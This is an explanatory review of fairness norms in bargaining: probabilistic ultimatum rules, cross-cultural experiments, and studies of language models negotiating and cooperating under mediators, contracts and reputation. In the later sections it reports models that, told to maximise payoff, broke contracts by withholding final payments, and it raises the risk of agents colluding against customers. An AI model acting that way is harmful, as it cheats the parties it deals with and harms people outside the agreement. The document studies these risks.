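Offering 5 coins would have earned the proposer 5 for certain. If the proposer keeps k coins, where k is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/k, so the proposer earns slightly less than 5 on average.

| Coins offered | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer expects, just under | Responder expects, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
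| **3** | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| **2** | 63% | 5 | 1.3 |
| **1** | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

A responder who refused every offer below 5 would discourage low offers just as well, but would get nothing from a proposer who sincerely believed that 4 was fair. Under the random rule, the responder accepts five in six of that proposer's offers.

### What the rule needs

The responder must be able to commit to its rule, because otherwise its threat to refuse 4 coins isn't credible. Proposers can also commit, and a commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, another post about the rule, objects that a proposer who has already fixed an offer won't react to a rule announced afterwards. Samin replies that the responder should use the same probabilities however the offer came about, so that proposers never gain by fixing a low offer in advance. But neither side has an arithmetical reason to yield first. As a critic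 of Samin's post points out, a proposer can use the same argument and ignore the responder's rule so that responders learn to give in.

The proposer also has to know the rule, and learning it from experience would be slow. If the responder accepts offers of 4 80 per cent of the time, the proposer expects 4.8 coins instead of 5. The proposer would need several hundred rounds to detect such a small difference reliably. The responder could make the difference larger by refusing more often, but would then lose more deals.

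The responder must also know what each deal is worth to the proposer. The probability depends only on the ratio between two of the proposer's possible gains, so their units don't matter. Choosing the fair division is harder, because "equal gains" has no meaning until both sides' gains are on a common scale. Yudkowsky leaves this problem open and assumes each agent already has an idea of the fair result.

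The responder also has to measure the proposer's gain against what the proposer would get elsewhere. Suppose a proposer can get 3 coins from someone else after a refusal, and the responder still considers 5 fair. If the responder accepts with probability p, a proposer who tries to keep 6 expects 6p + 3(1 − p) coins, which is less than 5 only if p is below two thirds. A responder who didn't know about the alternative and accepted five times in six would make overclaiming profitable.

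The rule fails if the proposer can make another offer after a refusal. The proposer could first offer 1 coin, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and then offer 5 if refused. It would expect to keep about 5 + 4/9 × 5 = 7.2 coins. Samin suggests refusing every offer before the proposer's final one and using the random rule only for that one. But a proposer may have an honest reason to improve an offer, for example because another deal fell through, and the responder can't always tell an honest improvement from a trick.

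Responders can overclaim too. A responder who considers 8 coins fair would accept 5 with a probability just under 2/5, so a proposer who cared only about coins would do best to offer 8. In Samin's solution, the proposer also randomizes. If a responder demands 6 and the proposer thinks 5 is fair, the proposer offers 6 slightly less than five times in six and otherwise makes an offer that the responder will refuse. The responder then earns slightly less than 5 coins on average.

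*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Many supporters of the rule also believe that agents should ignore threats, meaning costly actions that benefit the threatener only if the other side gives in, and refusing 4 coins seems to be one. Some replies distinguish a threat from a refusal by whether the demand is fair, and one adds that the standard of fairness has to come from outside the game's payoffs. But two agents with different standards will then disagree about which of them is making the threat.

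Later work has tried to rely less on a shared idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitative. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) looks for changes to the way agents bargain that would leave every party better off whatever its original strategy. For instance, the companies with the machine might agree to rent it out whenever their claims clashed, but otherwise bargain exactly as before. The last condition matters because making a clash less harmful would tempt both to claim more. DiGiovanni acknowledges that agents may not adopt such changes, and also warns that two agents could each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either could check what the other had done.

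### How human standards differ

People hold different standards too. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) ran experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. The sum to divide was a day's local wage, and the populations' average offers in the Ultimatum Game ranged from 25 to 51 per cent of it.

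Offers were higher where people bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or fishing for it. People who practised Christianity or Islam also offered more, but very few participants practised neither. This effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between continents. Responders in larger communities were more willing to refuse offers. In the researchers' statistical model, the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero in a community of 50 people and half of the sum in one of 5,000.

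People in small communities refuse low offers least often, which Henrich and colleagues see as evidence against Nowak and colleagues' suggestion that people who refuse low offers are treating a single game as a repeated one. If that were the whole explanation, people in small communities should refuse most often, because they deal with the same neighbours all their lives. The study compares existing societies, so it can't establish that markets or large communities caused the differences.

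A proposer who offers 25 per cent would do well where most responders accept anything and badly where most insist on half. With the random rule, a responder who insists on half would accept that offer just under two thirds of the time. Offering more doesn't always prevent refusal. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that responders in experiments in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half, either because they disliked the inequality or because they didn't want to owe a large favour.

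### Models from different developers

Language models also often fail to agree on an outcome when they can't talk. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), pairs of models played games in which both sides gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones, like the concert game. They chose the same option 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family were better at matching each other's choices without communicating. Models from different developers may therefore have fewer shared expectations.

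When models can negotiate, disagreement about fairness seems to affect how they split the gains more than whether they reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models negotiate a quantity of goods and a payment. The table shows the buyer's average percentage share of the gains for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
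|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Qwen gave buyers the most when it was selling and got the most when it was buying. GPT-5.2 got the least as a buyer and, as a seller, gave buyers less than Qwen did. The models would produce this pattern if each had its own idea of what a buyer should get and applied it both when buying and when selling. Bargaining tactics could also explain the pattern. Liang and Xu report that Gemini opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gains, while Qwen as a seller tended to add a margin to its costs and make passive counter-offers.

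All 1,440 negotiations between different developers' models ended in agreement. One possible reason is that language models tend to accept offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that older models accepted most offers, and the weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations. The leading models almost never accepted such contracts, so they were not simply accepting any offer. Across the main experiments, the models took about three rounds to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. By Liang and Xu's measure, this delay used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains.

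Instructions can cause bargaining to break down again. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of an automated vehicle and a human-driven one. They agreed in 99 per cent of trials when both were told to be fair and in 32 per cent when both were told to be aggressive. The rate was 84 per cent when only the automated vehicle's agent was told to be fair, and 55 per cent when only the human-driven vehicle's agent was. Because these agents differed in how hard they bargained rather than in what they thought was fair, a closer test of Stastny and colleagues' result would give two models different impartial standards and let each refuse divisions that violated its own.

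Agents can also agree and still get a poor result. In the negotiations reported in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude got close to the highest possible total in 21.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 per cent, but only about 8 per cent of either model's results were both efficient and reasonably even. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents with different projects shared a set of resources. They asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, which saved each from having to find out what the other needed, but nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result.

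## Repetition and reputation compared with mediators and contracts

Tit-for-tat, reputations and refusals of unfair offers all work after a player has acted, when others reward or punish what it did. Players can also commit themselves beforehand, by handing their decision to a third party or signing an agreement that penalises defection. Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of mechanism on the same language models and games, in what they describe as the first comparative study of its kind.

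### Two ways to commit in advance

A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, and all the players know its full plan beforehand. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. One possible mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

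| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns Row less than defecting, and it earns more if Column delegates too. The mediator in effect makes a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does, which the players cannot make by themselves.

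A contract moves points between the players according to what they do. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example in which a defector pays the other player 1.5 points. With the payoffs above, the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more than defecting, whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice, because a player gains 1 point by defecting when there is no payment.

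A harder problem is deciding who writes the contract, because that affects how the gains are divided. Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract and the others only accept or reject it. They prove that if the proposer has enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. But the proposer takes the whole gain. In the example, both players earn 1 point if the responder rejects the contract, so the proposer can also demand a signing fee of 1 point. The proposer then ends up with 3 points and the responder with 1. The contract resolves the Prisoner's Dilemma by turning it into an Ultimatum Game, in which a purely self-interested responder accepts the worst terms. If several agents can propose contracts, the highest total is no longer certain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness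 should limit the size of payments, though this may lower the total payoff.

### How the comparison worked

Tewolde and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-by-two Trust Game, a public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the public goods game, three players can each put a point into a fund, which grows by half and is split equally among them. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both charge 5, either can earn 6 by charging 4 instead, and repeated undercutting takes both prices down to 2.

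The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Each model had instructions to maximise its own total points, and the moves had neutral labels. The models answered with a percentage chance for each move. Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, a model kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds and was told that another round would follow with a probability of 0.8. A defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point, but the defector would then lose an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment, so the memory is long enough to make defection a net loss. Under reputation, partners changed every round. The basic version showed a model its partner's recent games, and the fuller version also showed the recent games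 of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

Each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, depending on which was being tested, and then voted for all the proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to sign the winning contract. A contract took effect only if every model signed it.

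### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can each support, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each do the same if δ is high enough.

The proof uses a grim trigger, as the folk theorem does. The players follow an agreed plan until someone departs from it, then switch to the bad equilibrium, which leaves them all worse off. The threat is credible because the punishment is a Nash equilibrium, so no player gains by refusing to carry it out.

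With reputations, a player becomes bad if it departs from the plan when all its partners are good, and others then play the bad equilibrium with it. This rule is an unforgiving form of simple standing. The proof needs the fuller record because players applying the rule must know whether a past defection was against a good partner or a bad one.

In the proof, the mediator follows the plan if every player delegates to it. Otherwise, it plays the bad equilibrium on behalf of those who delegated. The contract pays players enough for cooperating that cooperation becomes a dominant strategy. Each player proposes and votes for only that mediator or contract, and plays the bad equilibrium if a different one wins the vote.

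But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms. A player who expects everybody else to reject every contract and defect gains nothing by being the only one willing to sign. The guarantee is also weaker for the versions of repetition and reputation that the models played, in which players see only the last few rounds. Tewolde and colleagues prove only that these versions can support cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on an empty threat.

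### How much cooperation each mechanism produced

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows their overall results, and the other columns show their results for each game on the same scale.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
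| **No mechanism** | 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **Repetition** | 77 | 89 | 33 | 36 | 59 |
| **Basic reputation** | 41 | 67 | 17 | 4 | 32 |
| **Fuller reputation** | 36 | 43 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| **Mediators** | 83 | 81 | 47 | 67 | 70 |
| **Contracts** | 84 | 78 | 88 | 71 | 80 |

Formal commitments did best overall, but their lead depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition came within 7 points of contracts, and in the Trust Game it beat both mediators and contracts. The largest gap was in the public goods game, where a player who defects in response to one free-rider also hurts the third player, while a contract penalizes only the free-rider.

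The Trust Game figures measure only how often investors invested, not how fairly the players divided the gains. After an investment, the two players have 20 points between them whether the trustee shares equally or keeps everything, so the average rises by the same amount either way. Under repetition, however, investors could see what the trustee had done and would probably have stopped investing if trustees had often kept everything.

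Contracts could also produce a high total payoff that was poorly divided. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player earns when everyone contributes. Claude's result varied greatly between the three runs, so a single bad contract may explain much of it.

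The vote helped make up for weak proposals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and 81 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. Mediators worked less well, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to well-designed ones.

### Why reputation lagged

The models cooperated less with the fuller record than with the basic one, even though the fuller record gave them information that the theorem requires. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the models had difficulty understanding the situation. A contract states the new incentives outright, and with a mediator the model only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the model must interpret a history, predict the partner's behaviour and decide how to respond, and the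 models had no agreed rule for judging what they read.

The models' behaviour fits this explanation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a record of cooperation brought little reward. Many models also defected before their partners had any record. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut between 50% and 100% of the time.

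In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better with a shorter memory or a lower δ, the chance of future rounds. A lower δ should make cooperation less attractive, so the models do not seem to have been weighing the future benefits of a good reputation. Reputation worked much better in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with gossip, where a message could explain why someone had refused to help. Those populations contained copies of a single model playing a different game, so the comparison is only suggestive. Tewolde also stresses that the ranking applies to the particular versions of each mechanism that were tested.

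### What selection changed

Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to whichever models earned most. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, the score fell from 7 to 2 per cent. It rose to 99 to 100 per cent under repetition, mediators and contracts. They left out reputation because partners change during the game, which makes it impossible to assign a payoff to each pairing of models.

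Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged 0.72 points, less than it would have earned from mutual defection, while each of the others averaged more than 1. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the others lost the partner they had been exploiting, and payoffs fell towards the level of mutual defection.

With mediators, the models that failed to cooperate earned less. GPT-4o got only 24 per cent of the possible gain, while both versions of Gemini got more than 85 per cent. As the weaker models' shares fell, the remaining models met partners willing to cooperate more often and earned more. Under repetition, a model that exploited its partner similarly lost that partner's cooperation later.

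GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified the dominant move, but it then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its disappearance is not clear evidence of selection against kindness. This randomness also made it a poor partner under mediators.

The simulation also changed only the proportions of six existing models, so no new strategies could appear. In Nowak's evolving populations, cooperation usually ended when new strategies stopped punishing defectors and other strategies exploited them. The results here therefore show only that the better earners among these six models cooperated well under the right rules. Training a new agent to exploit the survivors would be a harder test.

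### What the models gave as reasons

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the reasoning behind each decision and mark which of 15 justifications it contained. They left out the version of Gemini without reasoning because it gave no explanations. The most common justifications were maximising one's own payoff and choosing a stable strategy in the game-theoretic sense. Conformity to social norms and dislike of inequality almost never appeared. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition, mostly from Gemini and Claude, but not under reputation.

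These findings suggest that the models could identify reasons for a selfish player to cooperate under the mechanisms. They are only weak evidence that the models have no norms of fairness, because the prompt instructed them to maximise their own points. A person given the same instruction might also explain a fair choice in terms of profit.

The written reasoning may also leave out some of what produced the choice, and GPT-5.2 judged its own explanations as well as its competitors'. A strategy can work as direct reciprocity without any mention of returning favours, just as tit-for-tat reciprocates without having motives. To find out whether a model has a norm of fairness, researchers would have to vary the instruction and see whether the model gives up points to avoid an unequal result. Jung and colleagues warn that the same score can come from very different behaviour, including compliance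 that a partner could easily exploit.

### Why one-shot defection was nearly universal

The five models other than GPT-4o almost always defected in the one-shot games, whereas three of the four ordinary models in Li and Shirado's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma almost always cooperated. The use of newer models explains part of the difference. The set-up must matter too, because GPT-4o cooperated 95 times out of 100 in Li and Shirado's study but only about half the time in this one. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash also defected when its reasoning was off.

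When a model is told to maximise its own points, defection is the correct answer to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but a small addition to the prompt can change the model's answer. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar they were to their partner. Two players who are sure to make the same choice are choosing between 2 points each and 1 point each, so similarity can be a reason to cooperate. Models from the Gemini, Grok and Qwen families cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable. According to Tewolde, it also made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or from arbitrary random data.

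The models' defection is therefore a response to a particular prompt and poor evidence of a lasting selfish character. It is compatible with the high cooperation rates Affonso found, since those models played repeated games, and repetition raised cooperation here as well.

### Changing the rules or changing the agents

Tewolde and colleagues favour mechanisms that do not require agents to be moral. A platform that hosts many companies' agents cannot control those agents' goals. Training or instructing an agent to be kind works only if its owner agrees, and the owner may earn more by removing that kindness, as with the guilt that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that agents built to put the group first can be exploited, and that engineers can set a self-driving car's rewards but not those of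 the people who use it.

A mediator, however, works only if everyone trusts it, it controls the moves of those who delegate, and players want to use it. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because its plan did not suit them or because they could exploit those who delegated. The researchers solved this by training the mediator to take each agent's incentives into account. In the simulations in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), learning agents did not all delegate to a mediator that punishes anyone who stays out. The paper's alternative, the Pareto mediator, ensures that those who delegate do no worse than if nobody had, and it produced higher total payoffs.

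A contract requires someone to observe what each party did, something of value to transfer between the parties, and a way to enforce payment. Tewolde and colleagues' experiments supplied all three automatically. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed the enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They instructed Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise their own payoff as customers or suppliers under an 11-week catering contract. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

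The models broke these contracts in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when playing the customer, and typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the goods. Nothing in the game followed that payment, so the reason for withholding it was the same one that leads players to defect in a known last round. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models more reliable. They were much better at defending themselves than at keeping contracts, and nearly always stopped fulfilling their side once a partner had cheated.

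Code can carry out some contracts automatically. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the right colour for each move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract executed by code, and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted during play. The models seem to have relied too heavily on the ordinary-language contracts, and they made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

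The form of the contract also affected how fairly the players shared the gains. Where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, contracts to cover each other's moves were often symmetrical. But when Wyse and colleagues let players trade points instead, only one side received points in 39 per cent of cases.

Enforcement is harder outside a game. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that users typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so there is no point in punishing the agent. A penalty would have to reach its owner or take effect before the agent is gone. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes that a third party trusted by both sides run a checkpoint that verifies each action against the contract before allowing it. The checkpoint could hold a customer's payment until the supplier proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking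 the customer again. That would prevent GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach, but only where the parties can define "complete" in a form that a program can check.

Where they cannot, the parties still depend on how the agents tend to behave. Sajja and colleagues cut breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent by telling models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the partner again. However, this lowered the models' earnings, especially as suppliers, so a profit-seeking owner has a reason to leave such instructions out.

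A disposition can be useful even if it is selfish. Piche and colleagues trained language models to reciprocate in a way that raised their own payoffs and resisted exploiters, without a mediator or an enforcer. An owner has less reason to remove such a trait than to remove guilt. Reciprocity still requires partners to meet often enough to respond to each other, whereas a mediator or contract can work between strangers who meet once.

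Reciprocity and formal commitments both serve the players, who may be cooperating at someone else's expense. Tewolde says future tests must cover the risk of collusion. A contract that fines any seller who cuts prices has the same structure as one that fines a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the customers who would pay more have no vote on it. Protecting them requires outside rules or agents that give some weight to other people's losses, and none of the mechanisms compared here provides either.
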